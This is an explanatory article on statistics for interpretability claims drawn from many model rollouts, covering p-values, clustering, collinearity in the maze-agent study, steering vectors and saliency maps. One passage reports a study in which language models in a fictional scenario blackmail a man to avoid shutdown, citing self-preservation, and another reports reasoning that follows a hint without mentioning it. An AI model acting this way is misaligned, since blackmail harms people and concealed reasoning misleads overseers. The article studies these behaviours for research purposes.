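# Statistical standards for interpretability claims drawn from many rollouts

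## What is a claim about many rollouts, and which statistical ideas does it need?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model produces the outputs it does. It often studies *rollouts*. A rollout is one complete run of a model or agent, from its starting prompt or state to its end. For a game-playing agent, a rollout is one game or one level, which researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call an episode. For a language model, it is one full response, including any reasoning before the answer. Software agents produce the longest rollouts. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work for hours or even days, as *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out, and people can hardly read the resulting text at scale.

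A *local explanation* accounts for one output, step or decision within such a run. An *aggregate claim* is a general statement about a model that rests on many local explanations, for instance that an agent plans ahead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the two to different lines of research, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how a model solves a whole class of problems.

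Moving from the local explanations to the aggregate claim means generalizing from a sample, and interpretability has few established practices for doing that. A 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers mostly from the AI company Anthropic, warns that in a young field nobody yet knows which summary statistics to trust. It also acknowledges that qualitative interpretability work has no equivalent of "statistical significance".

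### A maze and a maths problem

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in the top right corner region. When it lay elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. A local explanation of a single run might be that the mouse took the path to the cheese because the cheese was close.

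To find out whether closeness matters in general, Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, generated 10,000 rollouts, each in a different maze. Only 5,239 of the mazes contained a "decision square", a point where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A regression (a formula fitted to predict an outcome from measured quantities) that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. This improvement of 11 percentage points is the main evidence for the aggregate claim that the layout of the maze influences which goal the agent pursues.

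In the second example, *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences of a language model's written reasoning matter for its final answer. They picked 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model write 100 new continuations from the point just before it, and kept those whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They defined the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the final answers from these continuations and the final answers the model reached when the original sentence stayed in place. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

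That score is a local explanation because it concerns one sentence in one solution to one problem. The aggregate claim is that sentences that lay out a plan or reconsider an earlier step tend to matter more than sentences that recall facts or calculate.

Many continuations are needed because a reasoning model picks each word partly at random. A prompt therefore determines a spread of possible chains of reasoning, and any single chain is one draw from it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how misleading one draw can be. They gave four models a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. Before making the threat, a model may write that its own survival takes precedence, and a reader of that one text would naturally conclude that self-preservation drove the decision. Macar and colleagues took 20 such texts per model, with 100 continuations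 per sentence, and kept resampling until the idea of survival had disappeared from the text. This barely changed the outcomes (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while sentences that formed the plan to blackmail had a larger effect. Self-preservation was a plausible explanation of a single text, but it is probably wrong as a general account of these models in this scenario.

### The tools that produce local explanations

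*Attribution* gives each input, or each internal part of a network, a score for its contribution to one output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if its value changed slightly; others hide pieces of the input and measure how the output changes. A saliency map shows the scores as a heat map over the pixels of an image.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, the values of its internal units as it processes an input. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of activations for each possible answer. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.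 They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

On a single board, the probes' predictions form a trail of arrows from boxes to targets, which looks very much like a plan. Such pictures weren't enough to support the general claim that the agent plans, so Bush and colleagues relied on the probes' accuracy across the test episodes and on experiments that steered the agent by altering the decoded plan inside the network. The steering experiments were necessary because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

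*SAE features* come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction is one feature. Researchers use this method because a single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. They, or a language model, look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and label it in words. A dictionary can hold many thousands of features.

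*Ablation* and *patching* change the network while it runs. In ablation, the researcher removes a part, for example by setting its activations to zero, and records how the output changes. In patching, the researcher overwrites some activations with values from another run. Mini and colleagues patched the maze network. They had picked out by eye 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations) at one layer that seemed to track the cheese's position. They then copied those channels' values from a run on one maze, the donor, into a run on another. When the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so the channels must carry a little information besides the cheese's position.

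### An invented example and its vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 10 times each, and every attempt lasts 50 steps, giving 200 rollouts and 10,000 steps. At each step the agent chooses an action, and an attribution method scores whether one SAE feature pushes towards or against that action. The feature pushes towards the chosen action in 52% of steps, where 50% would mean no relation. The researcher wants to claim that this feature promotes the actions the agent takes.

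The *population* is everything the claim covers, perhaps every step the agent would ever take on tasks of this kind. The *sample* is the part the researcher has observed, here the 10,000 steps. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the claim is about, including the population over which the researcher averages it. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article for sociologists, asks researchers to define this quantity without relying on any statistical model.

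The 52% could describe only these 20 tasks or estimate the share for all similar tasks, which are different estimands. NIST, the US standards institute, made the same distinction for AI benchmarks in a 2026 publication, AI 800-3. According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

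Comparisons between agents raise the same problem. Gao and colleagues labelled the behaviour in 100 recorded runs from each of three agents. Carrying out actions made up 29.5% of the labelled behaviour for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent. Both agents repair software, but their runs may not have covered the same issues, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap. An estimand for the claim "SWE-Agent acts more" would have to specify the issues on which the agents are compared.

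A change of estimand can also reverse a finding. Bogdan and colleagues tried an older measure of importance on their 20 solutions, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. The calculating sentences moved the answer most by this measure, but the planning and backtracking sentences did under resampling. Neither result is a mistake, because a calculation can shift the answer a great deal even when an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, lists a mismatch between estimand and claim among four basic ways interpretability findings fail. Its example is researchers reporting that a network computes a concept because a probe can read that concept from the network.

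Even with the estimand fixed, another sample would give a somewhat different number. Grietzer ran into this with the maze agent. In the first batch of runs, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seemed to add a little to the predictions; in a second batch of 10,000, dropping it cost no accuracy at all. The *standard error* is the typical size of such sample-to-sample variation in an estimate. If the 10,000 invented steps were all independent of one another, the standard error under a true share of 50% would be

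√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided its assumptions hold. In this case it extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 51% to 53%.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that the true share is 50%. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Since 52% is four standard errors from 50%, the p-value is about 0.00006. By a common convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

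*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis if an effect of a given size exists. Still assuming independent steps, a true share of 52% would produce a significant result in about 98% of studies with 10,000 steps, but in only about 24% of studies with 1,000. *Effect size* is how large a difference or association is, which is separate from how strong the evidence is that it differs from zero. In this example, it is two percentage points. *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, a guide for interpretability researchers, recommends treating a probe's accuracy as an effect size too.

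### What a p-value does not mean

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.00006 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.006% chance of being true, or that there is a 0.006% chance that chance alone produced the result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists these two errors first among 25 common misreadings. It is just as common to conclude wrongly that a p-value above 0.05 shows an effect is absent, when the same data may fit many other hypotheses equally well or better.

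A p-value also doesn't measure the size or importance of an effect. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that observe the same difference, 3 units. If the standard error is 2 in the first trial and 1 in the second, the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016), issued for the American Statistical Association, add that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. This matters in interpretability, where researchers may easily be able to generate a few thousand more rollouts.

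The most important point for aggregate claims is that a p-value tests all of its assumptions together, as Greenland and colleagues stress, and a small value does not show which of them is false. In the invented example, those assumptions include that the steps are independent and that the researcher did not choose this feature because its p-value was small. If either is false, a p-value of 0.00006 could appear even if the feature has no connection to the agent's choices. The confidence interval from 51% to 53% rests on the same assumptions, so reporting it instead would not remove the problem.

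Training does not reliably protect people from these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. Presenting estimates with confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high.

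### What the 52% leaves open

Before the researcher can write the sentence about the feature, the number has to survive some questions that its p-value cannot settle.

- How many observations are there? Each step in an attempt follows from the one before, and ten attempts share each task. One could count 10,000 steps, 200 rollouts or 20 tasks.
- How many features did the researcher try? The 52% may belong to the only feature tested, or to the most striking of several thousand.
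- Do two percentage points matter? A feature could lean towards the chosen action slightly more often than not and still have next to no influence on what the agent does.
- Compared with what? The figure of 50% assumes that an irrelevant feature would behave like a fair coin, and the attribution method might give 52% for a feature picked at random, or for a network with no training.

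## What is lost between a local explanation and a global claim?

A figure such as 52% depends on several decisions made before a researcher tests whether it differs from 50%. An aggregate claim usually takes five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

1. The researcher chooses the rollouts. If they come from a handful of tasks, or only from runs that ended a certain way, they may misrepresent the population the claim covers.
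2. The researcher scores each step with an explanation method. The scores can be noisy, or no higher than a random concept would get, or about something other than the claim.
3. The researcher combines the scores into a mean, a share, a correlation or a regression. Opposite effects can cancel out, and when variables overlap it can be unclear which of them matters.
4. The researcher puts the number into words. "The feature pushes towards the chosen action in 52% of steps" easily turns into "the feature promotes the agent's actions", which is a claim about causes.
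5. The researcher extends the claim to new tasks, prompts or networks, where the relation may not hold.

### Choosing rollouts and scoring their steps

The easiest way to score a step of written reasoning is to read it and judge how much it matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares such judgments with measurements. It defines a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability that the model ends at its original answer, estimated from 50 fresh continuations at each step. In one response to a geometry problem, two similar sentences raised the possibility of a mistake. The earlier one changed nothing, while the later one uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges beat a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but fell well short of the best score possible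 given the measurement noise.

The choice of problems also affected the totals. Almost every response to hard competition problems contained at least one step that mattered, but fewer responses to easy problems did. Any general claim about how often reasoning steps matter therefore depends on which problems were sampled. When Du and colleagues studied a model in its long "thinking" mode, they also excluded responses of more than 600 steps because of the cost, leaving 81% of the responses. The totals would not show whether very long responses work differently.

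In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is inadequate evidence, however carefully one reads it. When a model answers in a single pass, its computation is fixed and a researcher can try to trace it, but a chain of reasoning is only one sample of the many the model could have produced. Claiming that a sentence caused the outcome requires comparing what tends to happen with and without it, and a single chain covers only one of those cases.

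Macar and colleagues begin their resampling as in *Thought Anchors*, and a judge model sorts each outcome into one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. The importance score from *Thought Anchors* counts every continuation that begins with a different idea, although the model may return to the original idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore added a stricter score that uses only the continuations in which the original idea never appears. They define an idea's *resilience* as the number of rounds of resampling it survives.

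The two scores lead to different aggregate claims about the same texts. By the simpler score, all kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario looked about equally important. Planning and self-preservation sentences differed in importance only under the stricter score. The self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

Macar and colleagues started only from texts that had ended in blackmail. That suits a question about what leads to blackmail, but it doesn't show how the same sentences affect runs where the model accepts its shutdown. The researchers call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive, since a model's internal state may differ from what it writes.

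They also tested the common shortcut of inserting a handwritten sentence and seeing whether the model changes course. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the outcome, as did sentences borrowed from other models. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some stopped the blackmail altogether. A researcher who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that the written reasoning hardly matters. This may not hold everywhere, since on mathematics problems handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan more often than resampled ones did (65% of cases against 55%).

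Some influences are spread across too many sentences to be explained by any single one. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each one a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt with no hint, adding a few more each time, and sampled 100 answers at each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Another effect of the hint was visible only across the whole collection, where the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

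The computing budget was divided differently in the study of job applications, with 500 chains of thought for each version of a resume but only one resample from each sentence. Scores were then averaged within groups of similar sentences. Scores for individual sentences are very noisy in this design, but the averages describe a kind of sentence rather than one sentence in one text. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes on all eight resumes, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. Naming the candidate lowered the chance on four resumes and raised it on a fifth, so an overall average for that kind of sentence would mean little. The results apply to borderline candidates, because resampling can't detect an influence on a decision that always comes out the same, and the study therefore used only resume prompts on which the model's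 answers already varied.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a researcher measures how much each of two features raises the score of a desired action in six rollouts. The numbers are invented.

| Rollout | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +8 |
| 2 | +1 | +7 |
| 3 | +2 | +6 |
| 4 | +3 | −4 |
| 5 | +2 | −3 |
| 6 | +2 | −2 |
| Mean | +2 | +2 |
| Rollouts with a positive effect | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

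Both features have a mean and median effect of +2, although feature B never has an effect near that size. Each feature raises the score by 2 on average, but anyone who relied on feature B in a particular rollout would be wrong half the time. The share of positive effects shows this, as would a plot of the six values.

Researchers found something close to feature B while studying *steering vectors*, which are directions added to a model's activations to make it behave in a certain way. To make one, researchers usually start with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. They record the difference in activations between the two answers, average it over many questions, and add the result to the activations while the model answers new questions. Early studies mostly reported how well this worked on average.

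Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs instead. They used 40 datasets, most of them about a behaviour or personality trait, and two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They applied each steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, and for each input fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer as the strength increased. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning the vector reduced the preference it was supposed to increase. Sometimes the slopes formed two clusters, one of them below zero.

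Part of the explanation was simply how the possible answers were labelled, as A and B or Yes and No. Tan and colleagues had randomized which label went with the target behaviour, but the models were still easier to steer when the target answer had one label rather than the other. The favoured label differed between datasets, and in some datasets this bias accounted for a large part of the variation between inputs. Randomizing balanced the labels across each dataset but didn't remove their effect on individual inputs, because each target answer still had one label or the other.

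Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average, but steering moved about a third of the inputs in the wrong direction, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. This count includes any negative shift in preference, however small, and such a shift does not always change the answer, so the figure is not the share of answers that steering spoiled.

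Braun and colleagues could partly predict where steering would fail. Steering worked better, and backfired less, when the activation differences from individual training questions pointed in similar directions. Averaging discards the spread among these local measurements, which helps to show whether their mean can be trusted. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that one fixed direction is too simple a description of many behaviours. Both studies used only Llama 2 and multiple-choice questions, so the proportions may well differ for newer models and for free text.

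### A regression on 5,239 mazes

The larger danger with a regression is confusing variables that rise and fall together. The maze study is a useful example because it reports the awkward details.

In their first analysis, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Using four distances, it correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always predicting the cheese. Three of the distances had negative coefficients, as expected, meaning that the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when they were longer. The fourth, from the decision square to the top right corner, had a positive coefficient, but its coefficient was negative when it was the only predictor. Mini and colleagues wrote that this confused them.

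A reader warned that even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when variables are correlated. Grietzer and a co-author then redid the statistics in a follow-up post, using 10,000 rollouts, of which 5,239 had a decision square. They tested 11 variables. Ten measured closeness to the cheese or the corner, either in a straight line or in steps along the path, and one was based on the cheese's coordinates. They tried each variable alone and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits into fitting and test data. Six variables beat the 71.4% baseline, the best of them with 77.5%. The other five, including every distance from the decision square to the corner, scored slightly below the baseline.

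They then combined variables, with these results:

| Variables in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| The same, plus one of the two distances from decision square to cheese | 81.7% or 81.9% |
| The same, plus both distances from decision square to cheese | 82.4% |
| All six variables that beat the baseline alone | 84.1% |

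The straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Variables this closely related are called *collinear*. Including both in the regression raises its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but adding either one when the other is already included raises it by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. This makes it much easier to show that closeness to the cheese matters than to show which kind of closeness matters.

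The *variance inflation factor* measures the damage. For two variables with correlation r, it is

1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65,

which agrees with the 4.64 and 4.66 that Peli and Alex report for these two distances. The variance of each coefficient is about 4.65 times what it would be if the variables were unrelated, so its standard error is a little more than twice as large. Peli and Alex treat a factor above 4 as a warning sign.

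Collinearity can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. If two distances are nearly equal in every maze, then −3 times one plus 1 times the other gives almost the same predictions as −2 times the first alone. The choice between these formulas depends on the few mazes where the distances differ most, so it might change with another sample. In the regression with six variables, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a coefficient of +1.142, although its coefficient was negative when it was used alone, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner had a coefficient of −2.522. Read literally, the positive coefficient would mean that a longer path between the cheese and the corner makes the cheese more attractive.

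Peli and Alex kept a variable only if its coefficient had the same sign when it was the only variable in the regression and when others were included. Three distances met this rule, and the 82.4% comes from them. In 200 regressions on random subsets of the variables, the signs of the two distances to the cheese never changed, but the straight-line distance from cheese to corner changed sign a few times.

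The rule is reasonable but not decisive. Adding two of the rejected variables raised the accuracy to 84.5%, so they carried some information. A distance can also have one effect on its own and a real, opposite effect when the other distances stay fixed. Peli and Alex call their analysis "extensive but non-rigorous" and say the statistician they consulted knew of no easy rigorous method for their situation, so they avoided strong conclusions.

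Their caution was justified when most patterns recurred in the second batch of 10,000 rollouts but the small contribution of the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese did not. This is unsurprising because the two distance measures are collinear. The number of steps to the cheese already carries most of the same information, so the small remainder can appear in one sample and not in another. Yet straight-line distance was the variable with the most interesting theoretical meaning, because an agent that simply values a reward less the longer it takes to reach would respond to the number of steps instead. After the second batch, Peli and Alex rated the evidence for the influence of straight-line distance as weak.

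Experiments can separate variables that a regression can't. Peli and Alex edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances, and the mouse became reliably less likely to head for the cheese. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

The edits also avoided a flaw in the outcome measure. The mouse chooses its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray, and it might reach distant cheese less often even if its preference at the decision square were the same. In the edited mazes, Peli and Alex looked directly at the probability of the first move towards the cheese.

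All these mazes tested the same trained network. Testing more mazes would make the description of this agent more precise, but it could not show whether another training run would produce an agent with the same habits.

### From a heat map to a sentence about an agent

Researchers sometimes use the bright pixels in a saliency map to draw conclusions about what an agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed this practice in research on game-playing agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about behaviour, and those 11 made 46 claims. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also used them to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs. For the other two, the researchers changed the game, for instance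 by adding a pellet in Pac-Man.

Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. A researcher can then alter the game itself and check whether the saliency changes as predicted. They did this for three claims, with agents they had trained on two Atari games.

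In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but this does not establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues tested that claim by mirroring the brick pattern from left to right, in one version together with the ball and paddle. If the claim were true, the mirrored tunnel should have stayed salient, but the pattern of saliency did not carry over. When they shifted the bricks sideways instead, the tunnel became less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right. Its saliency evidently depended on where it was. They plotted these results without giving a summary number.

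The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display is often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent may use the score to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the score now and then, showing random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of each change over the first 1,000 time steps. All four changes affected how many points the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the display does influence play. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course throughout. For object saliency, a method that hides whole objects, the correlation between the change in points and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

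Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these four correlations were insignificant, but in their appendix only the one for the frozen score is insignificant, with a p-value of 0.20, and the other three have p-values below 0.001. The p-values are hard to interpret because they were calculated as if 1,000 successive moments of play were independent. The sizes of the correlations support the main point better, since even the largest of the four, 0.274, corresponds to only about 7.5% of the variance (0.274²). Two other kinds of saliency map gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02 and between 0.261 and 0.286.

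The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency correlated significantly with distance for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions (−0.275 and +0.119). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, all five correlations were between −0.063 and +0.039, and the smallest p-value was 0.47.

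Their appendix repeats the analysis with perturbation saliency, which blurs small regions of the image. During ordinary play, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.191 to −0.320 and very small p-values. An observer would have had good reason to believe the claim. Once Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one correlation remained significant, at −0.126 (p = 0.01), although the tests on the other four enemies used fewer observations and could have missed a weak effect. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them.

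### Carrying a claim to new inputs

An aggregate claim nearly always covers inputs beyond those used to produce it. Tan and colleagues tested how well steering vectors generalise to such inputs by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked better on the original prompts generally also worked better on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. But some behaviours became hard to steer after ordinary changes to the prompt. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed the model's usual behaviour. This is a problem because people mostly want steering to make a model do what it otherwise would not.

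Research on circuits raises the same issue. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's parts and connections that can largely reproduce its behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers typically score every connection on every example, average the scores, and keep the highest-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the averaged examples rely on different mechanisms. They mixed two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box, and measured how much of the full model's performance each circuit recovered. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 would match the full model. A circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Averaging had combined two mechanisms into one circuit,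 and the mixed circuit's high scores alone could not distinguish this from a single mechanism that serves both tasks.

The same can happen within what people regard as a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, which differed in, for instance, wording or the number of people mentioned. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two circuits transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in the remaining 7. For one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

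*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces one circuit per prompt instead of averaging at the start. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". In the language model GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separated groups according to which name came first. How the scores are combined may also matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), switching from the sum of the scores to their median and also changing the patching method produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086, where 1 would mean identical circuits. Since both choices changed at once, the median may not be the main cause.

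Circuits that look different can still be the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted contained different connections for rare and common words. But connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same group of words returned different circuits.

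Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks on a task with two rules, confirmed that each rule relied on different parts of the network, and found that the same tests detected this. They distinguished one mechanism from two by running each circuit on inputs it had not been built from. A list of connections would not have been enough to tell them apart in either case.

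## How many independent observations does a set of rollouts contain?

The invented agent took 10,000 steps in 200 rollouts on 20 tasks. Its standard error of half a percentage point was calculated as if all 10,000 steps were independent, meaning that one step's score would not help predict another's. Steps are rarely independent because the data are nested. The tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model writes make up steps, steps make up rollouts, several rollouts start from the same prompt or task, and usually all the rollouts come from one trained network.

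Observations from the same rollout, task or network tend to be alike. Neighbouring steps in a rollout are similar because the agent is in much the same situation, perhaps halfway through the same plan. Rollouts of one task share its difficulty and wording, and all rollouts of one network share whatever its training run happened to produce. An *independent unit* is the largest group of observations that share a source of variation, such as a task, a prompt or a training run. The number of these units limits the evidence, however many observations each one contains.

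Ecologists call ignoring this *pseudoreplication*, which Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment was not replicated or the replicates were not statistically independent. Suppose a biologist heats one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The 100 samples describe the two ponds well, but any two ponds differ, so the biologist cannot tell from them whether heating made the difference. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 field experiments. According to *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996), the share was 48% among the 101 experiments that used statistical tests.

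Hurlbert's later retrospective, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), lists three common forms of pseudoreplication: simple, temporal and sacrificial. All three have counterparts in work on rollouts. The simple form, as in the pond example, occurs when a researcher compares two training methods using thousands of rollouts but only one network per method. The temporal form occurs when a researcher counts the successive steps of one rollout as separate replicates. The sacrificial form occurs when a researcher has many tasks but pools all their steps before testing, which discards the information about how much the tasks differ.

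### The design effect

A short calculation shows what dependence costs. Suppose n observations, each with variance σ², fall into k groups of m. Any two observations from the same group have correlation ρ, and observations from different groups have none. This ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. The sum of the m observations in one group has m variance terms of σ² and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ², so its variance is

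mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The groups are independent, so their variances add up. Multiplying by k and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall mean:

(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the usual formula for independent observations. The second is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It equals 1 when ρ is 0 and m when ρ is 1, in which case each group is only as informative as a single observation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

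Suppose the correlation ρ between steps of the same rollout is 0.2. With 50 steps per rollout, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 10.8, which raises it from 0.5 to 1.64 percentage points. The observed 52% is then 1.2 standard errors from 50% instead of 4, and the p-value rises from 0.00006 to about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.02, which few people would notice in a plot, would nearly double the variance of the estimate.

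Rollouts of the same task may also be alike. Suppose two steps from different rollouts of one task have a correlation of 0.05. Each step then has 49 companions in its own rollout and 450 in the other nine rollouts of its task, and the design effect becomes

1 + 49 × 0.2 + 450 × 0.05 = 33.3.

The weaker correlation reduces the effective number of independent observations more because it applies to many more pairs. The table shows how many independent observations 10,000 steps are equivalent to under these assumptions, and how that number would change if the researcher spread the same number of steps over more tasks.

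| Assumptions | Design effect | Effective number of steps | Standard errors between 52% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps independent | 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Correlation within rollouts only | 10.8 | 926 | 1.2 |
| Both correlations, 20 tasks with 10 rollouts each | 33.3 | 300 | 0.7 |
| Both correlations, 100 tasks with 2 rollouts each | 13.3 | 752 | 1.1 |

Running the same 20 tasks more often would help very little. With both correlations, the effective number of steps cannot exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, however many rollouts each task gets.

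### How large the correlation is in practice

The design effect requires a value for ρ and groups of equal size. A *clustered standard error* needs neither, because it takes the dependence directly from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, and gives this formula:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ].

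SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the scores of two different observations in the same group, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum includes every such pair in both orders. If scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table below comes from squaring Miller's ratio and solving the design effect for ρ, using the average group size. These values are approximate because the groups in a benchmark can differ in size.

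| Benchmark | A group consists of | Questions | Groups | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | translations of one problem | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

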